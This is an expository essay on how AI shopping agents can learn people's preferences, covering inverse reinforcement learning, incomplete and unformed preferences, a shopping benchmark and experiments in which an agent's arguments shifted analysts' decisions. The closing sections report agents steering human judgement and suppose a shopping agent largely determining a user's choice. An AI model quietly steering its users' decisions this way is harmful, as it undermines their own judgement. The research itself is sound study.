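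People's choices can also conflict with what they would say they want. Ellis and Huang mention two possible reasons: people favour immediate rewards, and they want to make a good impression. An agent may conclude that Ruth wants celebrity memoirs if it learns from her purchases, but Proust if it learns from her instructions. Choices between lottery tickets involve no such obvious conflict.

### The same goal, different instructions

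Writing instructions is a skill, and people with less of it can lose out even if they know what they want. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere, and the buyer could get a similar one for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents won a larger share. Before submitting, they saw good and bad examples and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

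The researchers had given everyone the same goal, so differences in taste could not explain differences in results. Yet results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and better models made little difference. The results depended on who had written the instructions. Characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about the writers. A numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%, but this figure may be somewhat inflated, because such summaries usually contain hundreds of numbers and can fit some of the variation by chance.

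Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. In Project Deal, however, instructions to bargain hard had little effect, and the choice of model mattered more. One possible reason is that Anthropic based each agent's instructions on Claude's interview with the participant. Participants didn't have to write a strategy themselves, which may have evened out differences in skill. If so, an agent that asks good questions could protect people who are bad at giving instructions.

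### Inferring preferences from behaviour

If people struggle to describe what they want, an agent could ignore their words and learn their preferences from their behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes what someone does and infers the *reward function* that the person is trying to maximise. This function gives a score to each action in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. They assume a very favourable case, in which the agent already knows what Ruth would do in every possible situation. Their argument has six steps:

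1. **Behaviour depends on both preferences and decision habits.** If R stands for Ruth's preferences and p for the habits that turn them into actions, then her behaviour is π = p(R). The agent can observe π but neither p nor R.
2. **Any preferences fit the behaviour.** Whatever R is, some set of habits would produce π. For example, Ruth might ignore her preferences and follow a fixed routine that happens to be π.
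3. **More observation can't help.** The agent already knows all of π, so it needs some other way to choose between explanations. The obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both p and R.
4. **Some absurd explanations are among the simplest.** Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than a description of π itself. Two absurd explanations add almost nothing to that description. In one, Ruth wants nothing and merely follows a routine. In the other, what she wants at every moment is exactly what she does.
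5. **Opposite preferences are about as simple as the true ones.** If R and p explain the behaviour, so do −R and −p. In this version Ruth wants the reverse of everything she really wants, and always picks what she likes least. Two minus signs hardly lengthen the program.
6. **The sensible explanation is more complicated.** It has to specify when Ruth's choices fall short of what she wants, and by how much. That takes information that is not in π.

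Simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations over the sensible one, and can't tell the sensible one from its opposite.

Some steps are more secure than others. The second is almost trivially true. The fourth and fifth hold only if the programming language is reasonable, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew which explanation was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for the sixth step but do not prove it. They point out, for instance, that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

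Suppose a colleague carries the books around the office and offers them one at a time, and Ruth always takes the first one. At least four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly.

| What Ruth wants | How she decides | What her agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| To get back to work quickly | Sensibly | Take the first book |
| The book she would most enjoy | She is too polite to refuse an offer | Look at all the books and take the best |
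| Nothing in particular | By habit | Take any book |
| To choose as late as possible | She always does the opposite of what she wants | Wait for the last book |

Suppose the first book offered to Ruth is e, which would give her 3 points of enjoyment, while a would give her 10. An agent that copies her takes e. Its regret is zero if she wants to get back to work and 7 if she was only being polite.

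Seeing her make other choices doesn't settle what she prefers. If she picks *a* when all the books are on a table and nobody is waiting, politeness may have held her back before, as most of us would conclude, or she may want a quick decision when somebody is waiting and a good book when nobody is. We can also extend the absurd explanations to cover the new choice, for example by supposing that her routine is "take the first book from a colleague, but take *a* from a table".

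A high match rate does not solve the problem either. All four explanations predict the same choices, so an agent could predict every one of them without identifying what Ruth wants. This matters if the target is her choice after reflection or her satisfaction afterwards. If the target is the choice she would make now, the agent can copy her behavior.

### How far ordinary assumptions help

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and conclude that an agent needs some of them too.

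Fairly modest assumptions are enough to rule out the strangest explanations of Ruth's behaviour. People rarely do the opposite of what they want at every opportunity, and someone who joins a book swap usually wants something to read. Standard methods already make such assumptions. The economic model that Ellis and Huang fitted to people's choices, for example, assumes that people usually choose the lottery they value more and otherwise make random mistakes. A language model has probably learned many more of them from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. The argument is therefore a strong objection to learning from behaviour with no assumptions about people, but a much weaker objection to the agents companies are likely to build.

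However, two explanations are still plausible. Ruth may have been in a hurry or she may have been polite, and both are so common that no general assumption about people can decide between them. The agent could ask her whether she was in a hurry. Her answer is also behaviour, so the agent has to assume that she is honest and understands her own motives, but that is reasonable for such a simple question.

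It is harder to tell whether a consistent pattern in someone's choices is a preference or a mistake. The people who took $30 for certain and then switched to the chance of $40 may value certainty for its own sake, or they may have misjudged the odds. An agent that copies the pattern will predict their later choices well in either case, and offering them more lotteries would only confirm the pattern. Asking them may not settle the question, because people disagree about which answer is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

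Shared assumptions also differ between groups. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. An agent that has learned its assumptions mostly from one culture may confidently misread people from another. For example, it might treat a customer who declines an offer twice as uninterested, when the customer was declining out of politeness and waiting for a third offer.

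### What a different intake can recover

If Ruth sees some real books during the intake, she will mention more of the preferences she would otherwise forget. The books should differ in as many ways as possible, since she won't remember that she dislikes novels written as letters unless she sees one.

When a reader has trouble describing her preferences, the agent could list features and ask how much each one matters. This worked well for homes and moderately well for films. The agent could also have her choose between a few pairs of books, describe her taste based on those choices, and ask her to correct the description. Her choices might reveal that short chapters matter to her, and she could explain that she picked a dinosaur book for her nephew. Ellis and Huang did not test such corrections, and people who misjudge which agent knows them better may also approve a bad description. In their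 experiment, replacing people's own instructions with ones written by Claude improved the match rate by only 2 points, but the experiment used lotteries, and there is more to describe about books.

None of these methods can show whether Ruth would want the agent to continue a firm pattern in her choices. Suppose she always buys the prize-winning novel of the year and tells the agent that she likes prize-winners. Her choices and her words agree, so the agent will keep buying prize-winners. It may also need to know what happens after the purchase. If she has given up on the last six before page 50, the agent has a reason to try something else, assuming people tend to finish books they enjoy.

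## Preferences that leave some options unranked

Every intake so far was meant to discover a ranking that Ruth already has, whether or not she can put it into words. But she may not have a ranking for some pairs of books. Her preference between two books is *incomplete* if she does not prefer either one and does not find them equally good.

Suppose a reader can have a thriller she would race through or a Russian novel she would learn from, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two copies of the same paperback, adding a free bookmark to one of the books would make her prefer that one. If her preference is incomplete, she still prefers neither after the bookmark is added.

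Ignorance and wavering can both look like having no ranking. Ruth may hesitate because she has not read the blurbs or does not know her own preference, and in either case she or her agent could still find out which book she prefers. Wavering is inconsistency in what she chooses, so she may prefer the thriller and still pick the Russian novel one time in ten, much as people changed their answers to repeated lottery choices. She may also have no ranking and never waver, because she always takes the book on the left.

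### A set of utility functions

Standard utility theory assumes that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) considered this assumption inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. He developed a theory without it, in which each option still has a single utility and a preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. In a correction, Aumann (1964) acknowledged that one of his theorems was false as stated and needed stronger assumptions.

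A single utility for each option has a drawback, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) point out in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. Any two numbers can be compared, so nobody can tell from the utilities which pairs the person leaves unranked. Dubra and colleagues instead represent the person by a set U of utility functions:

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

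Here p and q are lotteries, and E_p(u) is the average utility of p under the function u. If p has the higher average under some functions and q has the higher average under others, the person does not rank them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested something like this in 1944 but never worked it out.

Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists for any finite list of books if the person's preferences between lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that someone who finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference between almost identical lotteries.

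To see how this works, suppose Ruth scores books on pleasure and learning. Book A is a thriller that scores 8 for pleasure and 3 for learning, or (8, 3). Book B is a Russian novel that scores (4, 7). A+ is the same thriller in larger print, which raises its scores to (8.5, 3). The utility of a book is

w × pleasure + (1 − w) × learning,

where w is the weight on pleasure. Ruth has no settled view about how much pleasure should count, so her set contains one function for every w from 0.3 to 0.7.

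| Weight on pleasure | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.50 | 4.65 | 6.10 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 5.75 | 5.50 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.85 | 4.90 |

A+ has a higher utility than A at every weight, so Ruth prefers it. B has a higher utility than both thrillers at a weight of 0.3 and a lower utility than both at 0.7, so she ranks neither thriller against B. The agent only has to check these two extremes, because each utility changes linearly with the weight.

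Ruth leaves the thriller and B unranked over a wide range of pleasure scores. If the thriller's learning score stays at 3, she ranks it below B only if its pleasure score is under about 5.7, and above B only if that score is over 13.3. The scale stops at 10, so no thriller with that learning score can rank above B. Ties are rare, because two books have the same utility at every weight only if they have the same scores for both pleasure and learning.

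### The small-improvement argument

The philosophers Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have all used versions of the small-improvement argument, which aims to show that such gaps exist. Applied to the three books, it has five steps:

1. Ruth does not prefer A to B or B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she found A and B equally good, she would have to prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than something exactly as good as B.
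5. She therefore does not find A and B equally good, and her preference between them is incomplete.

One reply is that Ruth has a ranking but doesn't know it. Perhaps her true weight on pleasure is 0.55, which makes A worth 5.75 and B worth 5.35, but she can only tell that the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Then step 1 is false, because she does prefer A. She would still hesitate over the same pairs, so her hesitation alone can't show whether she lacks a ranking or has one she doesn't know.

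People can have preferences they are unaware of. A reader might favor books with short chapters without noticing, for example. But a hidden preference should have some observable effect. If Ruth has read both books, cannot rank them, and picks each about half the time, it is hard to say what would make it true that she prefers A. The claim that she has a hidden preference is more convincing if she nearly always picks A when made to choose.

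The other reply is that "better" is vague, as "tall" is. John Broome defended a view of this kind in his 1997 essay *Is incommensurability vagueness?* On this view, each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is one acceptable way to make Ruth's "better" precise. A is better than B on some of these weights and worse on others, so "A is better than B" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. But every weight produces a complete ranking, so on all of them A is better, B is better, or the two are equal. Step 1 then fails because it treats an unclear comparison as a definite "no".

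The first reply matters much more to an agent than the second. If Ruth has a hidden ranking, the agent's mistakes about A and B belong to the information gap, and a better intake might prevent them. If "better" is vague, her preferences are complete in a technical sense, but the agent still has no fact to discover about which book is better.

### Letting people decline to choose

Incomplete preferences are hard to detect by asking people to choose, because people will pick something whether or not they have a preference. Experimenters therefore offer a way to avoid choosing, which people with complete preferences should have little reason to use.

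Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure sum until a later session. Someone who prefers one option, or finds the two equally good, gains nothing by waiting. People paid to wait anyway, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion depends on assuming a link between incomplete preferences and a wish to stay flexible. A person with a definite preference today might also pay to wait if she expects to feel differently next week.

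In their own experiment, participants made 21 choices between two urns, each holding a total of 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. Over the 21 choices, the first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. A colleague had filled the second urn, and nobody else knew the proportions. Participants could choose either urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair coin toss settled the choice.

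Someone whose best estimate is that the second urn holds 50 red balls should be indifferent in at most one of the 21 choices. Someone who has no best estimate, and can only say that the number is between 40 and 60, can't rank this urn against one with 45, 50 or 55 red balls, and may leave all three choices to chance. In this case the gap in her ranking comes from her beliefs about the urn, not her tastes.

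About half of the participants left the choice to chance more than once. Hardly anyone did when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. A liking for randomising, perhaps as a hedge against an unlucky urn, is harder to rule out. Cettolin and Riedl added an experiment on rival explanations to the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). According to *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), Cettolin and Riedl concluded that incompleteness explains some of the randomising and a taste for randomising explains the rest.

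Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 Americans online and had them compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if not, while another paid $2 or $14. For each of 50 pairs, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they did not know how the two ranked.

The payment gave participants a reason to answer honestly. An algorithm used their answers to estimate which of two new gambles they would want, and some participants received a bonus based on that estimate. The algorithm ignored every pair marked "don't know". Participants could therefore improve the estimate by choosing when they had a preference, and avoid distorting it by answering "don't know" when they had none.

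Although 39% of participants declined to rank at least one pair, only about 3% of all comparisons went unranked. Participants also seemed to distinguish declining to rank two gambles from ranking them equally. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them equally and fewer than 1% declined. Ties usually involved similar gambles, while the pairs that people declined to rank were less alike, as with the thriller and the Russian novel.

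Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of this. In separate groups that knew the exact probabilities, 37% of participants still declined at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps came mainly from unsettled attitudes to risk.

People can also answer "don't know" out of ignorance. In another version, the researchers hid some of the payments. One gamble paid $14 or an unknown amount x, and the other paid $14 or a different unknown amount y. More than a third of people declined to rank this pair, and about half declined when the payments were complicated sums involving x and y. These people may have had complete preferences about money and lacked only the information or patience to apply them. Ruth might likewise answer "don't know" about two books because she has heard of neither.

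### How common the gaps are

The share of people who decline to rank options depends heavily on how an experiment lets them decline. Nielsen and Rigotti review several earlier experiments. In the 1980s, Cohen and colleagues offered an "I do not know" answer, but the experimenter then chose for anyone who gave it. Cubitt and colleagues (2015) had people mark where they were unsure on a list of prices, but still made them name the point where they would switch. Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2021) let people pay a little to put off choosing a headset.

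In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own income, health and social relations with those of alternative lives, and let them answer "Don't know". People who gave that answer took longer to respond and tended to give it early on, which suggests real difficulty more than boredom.

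| Experiment | How people could avoid ranking two options | Share who did so |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Let the experimenter choose | About 10% |
| Burone and Decancq | Answer "Don't know" about a life | 26% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Pay to postpone | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Answer "don't know" about a gamble | 39% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Leave it to chance more than once | About 50% |
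| Cubitt and colleagues | Mark prices as "not sure" | 87% |

These figures count people, so they tend to rise with the number of questions. To estimate how much incompleteness limits an agent, we need the share of comparisons left unranked, which was about 3% for Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles.

That share may be too low, because people can only report the gaps they are aware of. Nielsen and Rigotti also asked about the same 50 pairs without the extra answers, so everyone had to pick a gamble. These forced choices contradicted 14% of the preferences people reported when they were free to decline. If we treat each contradiction as a sign of a hidden gap, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

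The 98% is much weaker evidence than it seems. Each person reported a preference in roughly 45 pairs, so if everyone had complete preferences but made random mistakes 14% of the time, more than 99% would contradict themselves at least once. People also make mistakes when there is nothing to be unsure about. They failed to report a preference for a gamble 11% of the time when it paid more whatever the word turned out to be.

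Where the contradictions occurred is better evidence. They were most common on the pairs that other people declined to rank, with correlations of about 0.8. Some pairs are evidently harder than others, but people could contradict themselves on a hard pair because they have no preference or because they have a slight one and often misjudge it.

An agent can also ask for the same preference in two ways. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes research in which direct choices conflict systematically with "matching" answers, where people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. An agent could ask Ruth how much a book with a pleasure score of 4 would have to teach her to be as good as the thriller A. At a weight of 0.3 the answer is 4.7, and at 0.7 it is 12.3, so any figure in between fits her preferences. If she says 6, then B, which scores 7 for learning,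 should be better than A. But she may still pick A when asked to choose between them. This could happen because she has no ranking and settles on a different weight for each question, or because she is bad at matching.

Researchers can check refusals for consistency too. Suppose Ruth picks A+ over A, and A over a dull thriller, but declines to choose between A+ and the dull thriller. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) classes this pattern as intransitive and notes that it can appear only where people are free to choose nothing. If Ruth's preferences are transitive, she prefers A+ to the dull thriller, and her refusal has some other cause, such as tiredness.

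### From missing rankings to a limit on accuracy

If Ruth has no ranking between two books, it seems that no agent can predict which she will pick. The argument goes as follows:

1. Ruth leaves a share s of the pairs in a test unranked.
2. The researchers make her pick a book from every pair.
3. On the unranked pairs, her picks are arbitrary, like tosses of a fair coin.
4. No agent can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average.
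5. On the other pairs, the agent can at best be right every time.

The highest possible accuracy is therefore

(1 − s) × 1 + s × 1/2 = 1 − s/2.

If s is 0.2, the ceiling is 90%. Wavering over books that Ruth does rank lowers it further.

s depends on the options as well as the person. Nielsen and Rigotti found an s of 3%, even though they picked the gambles partly because they expected people to have trouble ranking them. At 3%, the ceiling would be 98.5%, far above the accuracy of any agent described so far. But each gamble has only two payments, both in dollars.

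The pleasure and learning model gives a rough estimate of how often two books are unranked. Suppose the two scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Two random books are unranked if one has the higher utility at one extreme weighting and the other has the higher utility at the other extreme. This happens with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the directions (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3).

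| Range of weights on pleasure | Share of pairs unranked | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13% | 94% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 24% | 88% |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 75% |

The value of s is higher if books that teach more tend to be less fun, because more pairs then involve a trade-off, and lower if the same books tend to score well on both. Nobody has measured the range of weights for a real reader, so these figures show only that moderate indecision about what matters could lower the ceiling by several points.

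Premise 2 holds for both Ellis and Huang's lottery choices and the book rankings in Project Swap. When it holds, ties have the same effect as gaps, because an indifferent person also has to pick something. Ties may be fairly common. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) let 138 people choose more than one good at once from 50 menus. Most behaved roughly as if they had a consistent ranking with at least one tie, and typically more than three.

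The third premise is the weakest. A person who has to rank a whole list can't toss a separate coin for every pair. Ruth prefers A+ to A, so she can put B first, last or between them. If she picks one of these three orders at random, A+ comes before B two times out of three, and B comes before A equally often. An agent that predicts A+, B, A therefore gets 78% of pairs right on average. Two of the three pairs are unranked, so the formula would put the ceiling at only 67%.

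Even separate picks may not be arbitrary. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, models people who try to complete their incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti likewise think it reasonable that people develop rules of thumb for pairs they cannot rank, and call for more research on how people choose when they have to. When forced to choose, their participants took about as long between gambles they had declined to rank (7.7 seconds) as between the others (7.6 seconds). But they had to choose only once from nearly every pair, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made the same choice again.

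If the best possible agent can predict a share h of Ruth's picks on unranked pairs, the ceiling becomes

1 − s × (1 − h).

If s is 0.2 and h is 80%, because Ruth usually takes the book with the more familiar author, the ceiling is 96% instead of 90%. The original formula is the case where h is 50%, which is when unranked pairs cause the largest loss. The loss disappears if her picks follow a rule that the agent can learn.

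We can't tell from Ruth's self-consistency alone how many of her picks are arbitrary. It could be the same whether she chose at random on a few pairs or made occasional mistakes on all of them, but the highest accuracy an agent could reach in predicting her picks would differ.

### Whether the misses matter

An agent's failure to predict an arbitrary pick may not matter. If Ruth has no preference between the thriller and the Russian novel, her agent can bring home either one without doing anything wrong. If the researchers make her choose and then count the agent's different choice as a mistake, their test is at fault. On this view, the 10 points lost when s is 0.2 are not a failure to represent her.

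Measuring regret supports the objection, at least for a single choice. Receiving A instead of B leaves Ruth 1.6 points worse off at a weight of 0.3 and 1.6 points better off at a weight of 0.7. Unless one weight has more authority than the others, nobody can say that the agent has made her worse off. Researchers could let people decline to rank a pair and leave those pairs out of the score, as Nielsen and Rigotti's algorithm did. An agent that was right about every pair Ruth does rank would then score 100%.

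The objection is convincing for one pick but not for a series of trades. Suppose Ruth's agent holds A+, swaps it for B, and later swaps B for A. Ruth could not reasonably complain about either trade on its own, but together they leave her with a thriller in small print when she could have kept the same thriller in large print. An agent that treats "neither is better" as if it meant "equally good" can end up with something Ruth definitely likes less.

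The objection also concerns only what the agent picks, but an agent may report a ranking too. If it settles on a weight of 0.5, it will report that Ruth finds A and B equally good and prefers A+ to B, and both claims are false. These errors may be harmless when the agent only chooses a book, since the book with the highest utility at any weight in her range is one that no other book beats. In a negotiation, however, the agent might pay an extra dollar to get A+ instead of B because of a preference she doesn't have.

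A single ranking also hides the other acceptable choices. Dubra and colleagues note that maximising one of Aumann's utilities finds one unbeaten option, whereas the full set of functions identifies every unbeaten option. If Ruth's agent could identify B as just as defensible as A+, it could let Tom have the thriller and take the Russian novel for her.

Burone and Decancq show how much can depend on the way someone fills the gaps. They asked what income, combined with perfect health and social relations, would be as good as each person's actual life. For someone with complete preferences the answer is a single figure, but for others it is a range. To rank everyone by well-being, the researchers had to turn each range into one number:

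(1 − α) × bottom of the range + α × top of the range.

When α is 0, people with wide ranges look badly off, and two thirds of those in the worst-off tenth had answered "Don't know". When α is 1, only 42% of the people in that tenth are still in it. Both values are consistent with every preference people expressed, and Burone and Decancq conclude that no value of α is neutral. An agent that picks a weight for Ruth makes the same kind of choice for her, usually without telling her.

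Unranked pairs are also hard to leave out of the score, because someone has to identify them first and Ruth may answer confidently from habit. If she always takes the book with the more familiar author when she has no preference, her answers will be consistent, and an agent that has noticed the habit can predict all of them. Its match rate would then be high on pairs where she has no preference for it to represent.

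This habit is harmless as long as the agent only imitates her picks. But the agent might conclude that she values famous authors and turn down an unknown writer's novel that scores higher on both pleasure and learning. To tell the habit from a preference, it could offer her a slightly worse book by a well-known author and a slightly better one of the same kind by an author she has never heard of. If fame only settles the pairs she can't rank, she should take the better book.

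## Preferences formed while answering

A preference is *unformed* if it does not exist until the person learns about the options or somebody asks. Suppose Ruth's agent asks which translation of the Russian novel she wants. If she didn't know there were several, she has no preference for the agent to discover. She may form one within a minute, once the agent explains that one translation is plain and another keeps the original's long sentences. By contrast, she already disliked novels written as letters and forgot to mention it. Ruth's preferences are incomplete, rather than unformed, if she knows two books well and still cannot rank them.

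### Different questions, different preferences

Which option people prefer can depend on how the question is asked, even when they know exactly what is on offer. The classic demonstration is Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). It used pairs of bets in which one offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one.

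In a hypothetical example, Ruth is offered a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $90, which both pay $9 on average. She chooses the likely $10. But when asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $8 for the likely $10 and $15 for the long shot. Her ranking of the bets depends on whether she is choosing between them or pricing them.

Acting on both answers would lose Ruth money. Suppose she is also willing to pay the prices she names. A trader sells her the long shot for $15, lets her exchange it for the likely $10, which she prefers, and then buys that bet from her for $8. She has lost $7 and holds neither bet.

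Ordinary wavering does not explain these reversals well, because it would produce them in both directions, and people rarely choose the long shot and then put a higher price on the likely prize. Asking the same questions twice doesn't reveal the problem. Ruth might name the same prices on Monday and Tuesday, and an agent that relied on them would still mispredict her choices.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often build a preference while they answer, and that the question influences how they do it. Asking people to price a bet in dollars draws their attention to the prizes, which favours the long shot. On this account, people had no ranking beforehand that either question could measure correctly.

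The economist Charles Plott gave the main reply, his discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to think before they can act on them, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question are a poor guide to what they prefer. Plott still took the reversals seriously. In 1979, he and David Grether had tried to show that they came from badly designed experiments, but found them again.

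The hypothesis is most plausible for choices that people repeat often and whose results they see quickly. Ruth can discover over a few years whether she likes long novels, but most people buy too few houses to learn much from the experience. A five-minute intake gives her no practice. If her answers become consistent, she may have discovered what she wants, or she may just be sticking to what she said first. Researchers could distinguish the two by starting different people with different questions and checking whether their answers converge, as they should if Plott is right.

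### Shoppers who have to learn first

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) studies people who don't know enough to have a preference. Its example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects what ground the boots can handle. Asking this person what lug depth they prefer is useless until somebody explains it.

Their model of such a user, CoPref, divides a product's features into three types. People already have a view on *search* features, such as price, so the agent only needs to ask. They need to see examples to form a view on *experience* features, and they need an explanation to form one on *credence* features, such as the difference between two fabrics. The simulated user starts with views on a few features and forms a view on another only when the agent uses the approach that suits its type.

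To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone requested examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. This shows that people often can't answer straight away, but it is weaker evidence that they formed a real preference, because the researchers counted any written answer as a preference and some people may have written something just to complete the form.

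CoShop, the benchmark built on this model, has 100 simulated users for each of three kinds of product. Each user has a target item, which a real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items and recommends five. The user then picks one, considering only the features they have formed a view on. The agent and user succeed if the user picks the target item.

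| Product | Best score | Model | Share of the user's preferences formed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 56% | GPT-5.2 | 46% |
| Films | 46% | GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Books | 20% | GPT-4.1 mini | 38% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but succeeded only 27.6% of the time on CoShop, so searching was not the main difficulty. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with users who could answer a question about any feature, and 27.7% with users who had to learn about some features first.

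The models relied too heavily on clarifying questions. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions and used a fifth of them to confirm something users had already said. None of the five models explained a technical feature unprompted, so users never formed a view on any credence feature. The models showed examples but often described only the features the user had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%.

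A user with few views also has trouble recognising the right item. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but users picked it only 56% of the time, a gap that better search could not have closed.

The scores for books probably understate how well an agent would do in real conversations. The researchers inferred each feature's type from purchase records and treated features that are rare in the catalogue as credence features. All 100 simulated readers therefore needed an explanation before they could have a view on a book's author, whereas Ruth can name her favourite author without help.

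CoShop also leaves out the possibility that worried Slovic. A simulated user can learn what they want but cannot end up wanting something else because of what the agent said, since the target item is fixed before the conversation starts and a view never changes once the user has formed it. *AcCoRD* (2026), a related benchmark, includes "triggered" preferences for unusual product options, which a user would be unlikely to want unprompted, but it also fixes these preferences in advance.

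### When the intake changes the target

Dividing the error into agent error, information gap and irreducible error is straightforward as long as the target stays the same. If the intake changes what Ruth will choose, it can change the irreducible error too.

Before the chat, Ruth would pick between two translations at random, so even a perfect predictor would be right only half the time. The agent then tells her that the modern translation is easier to read, and she now picks it nine times out of ten. The irreducible error on this pair has fallen from 50% to 10%, although the agent has learned nothing about her taste. It could have reduced the error just as much by praising the older translation instead.

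Suppose Ruth chooses from the same pairs of books before and after a long chat, and the agent predicts her choices both times. If M(A, C) is the match rate between predictions A and choices C, with 0 for before the chat and 1 for after, the improvement has two parts:

M(A₁, C₁) − M(A₀, C₀) = [M(A₁, C₀) − M(A₀, C₀)] + [M(A₁, C₁) − M(A₁, C₀)].

The first bracket measures how much better the new predictions fit Ruth's original choices, and the second measures how much closer her choices have moved to the new predictions. If the match rate rises from 61% to 70%, but the new predictions match only 64% of her original choices, then 3 points of the rise come from predicting her original choices better and 6 come from changes in her choices.

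Those 6 points may have a harmless cause. Ruth may have learned something true about the books, or thought about them properly for the first time. She may also have adopted a view that the agent happened to favour. A study that records her choices only after the intake can't distinguish between these explanations. The GATE experiments have the same limitation, since the model's questions may have worked better than written prompts partly because they changed people's judgements.

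### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

A randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) shows how far an agent can move people's decisions. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advice scheme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about method and then recommend whether to expand the scheme. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

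Both options were defensible each time, and a coin toss decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had to argue honestly for its side, without distorting the data.

The analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin determined 72% of these decisions. The other 28% would have matched the coin half the time, which adds the remaining 14 percentage points. Obozrevatel's news report on the trial, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives figures from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity.

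An agent could therefore have predicted 86% of these decisions by assuming that the analyst would agree with it, without knowing anything about the analyst. That is higher than any match rate for individual people in the studies of lotteries, surveys and life choices, except the score on easy lotteries.

Some analysts had taken a side before the agent made its case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, another news report, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. Since the coin made agreement and disagreement equally likely, they ended up on the agent's side about 77% of the time. The average for all decisions was 86%, so analysts who had not yet taken a side must have followed the agent even more often. This is consistent with unformed views being easier to change than formed ones, though formed views also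 changed often.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the scheme to all farms when the agent favoured that, compared with 36% when it did not, and the registered analysis found no statistically significant effect (p = 0.069). But by then the analysts had results to go on, which depended on their earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, knowing which options the agent had favoured in those decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the scheme correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A shopping agent could similarly leave the final choice to Ruth and still largely determine it, by influencing whether she compares books by length or by reviews.

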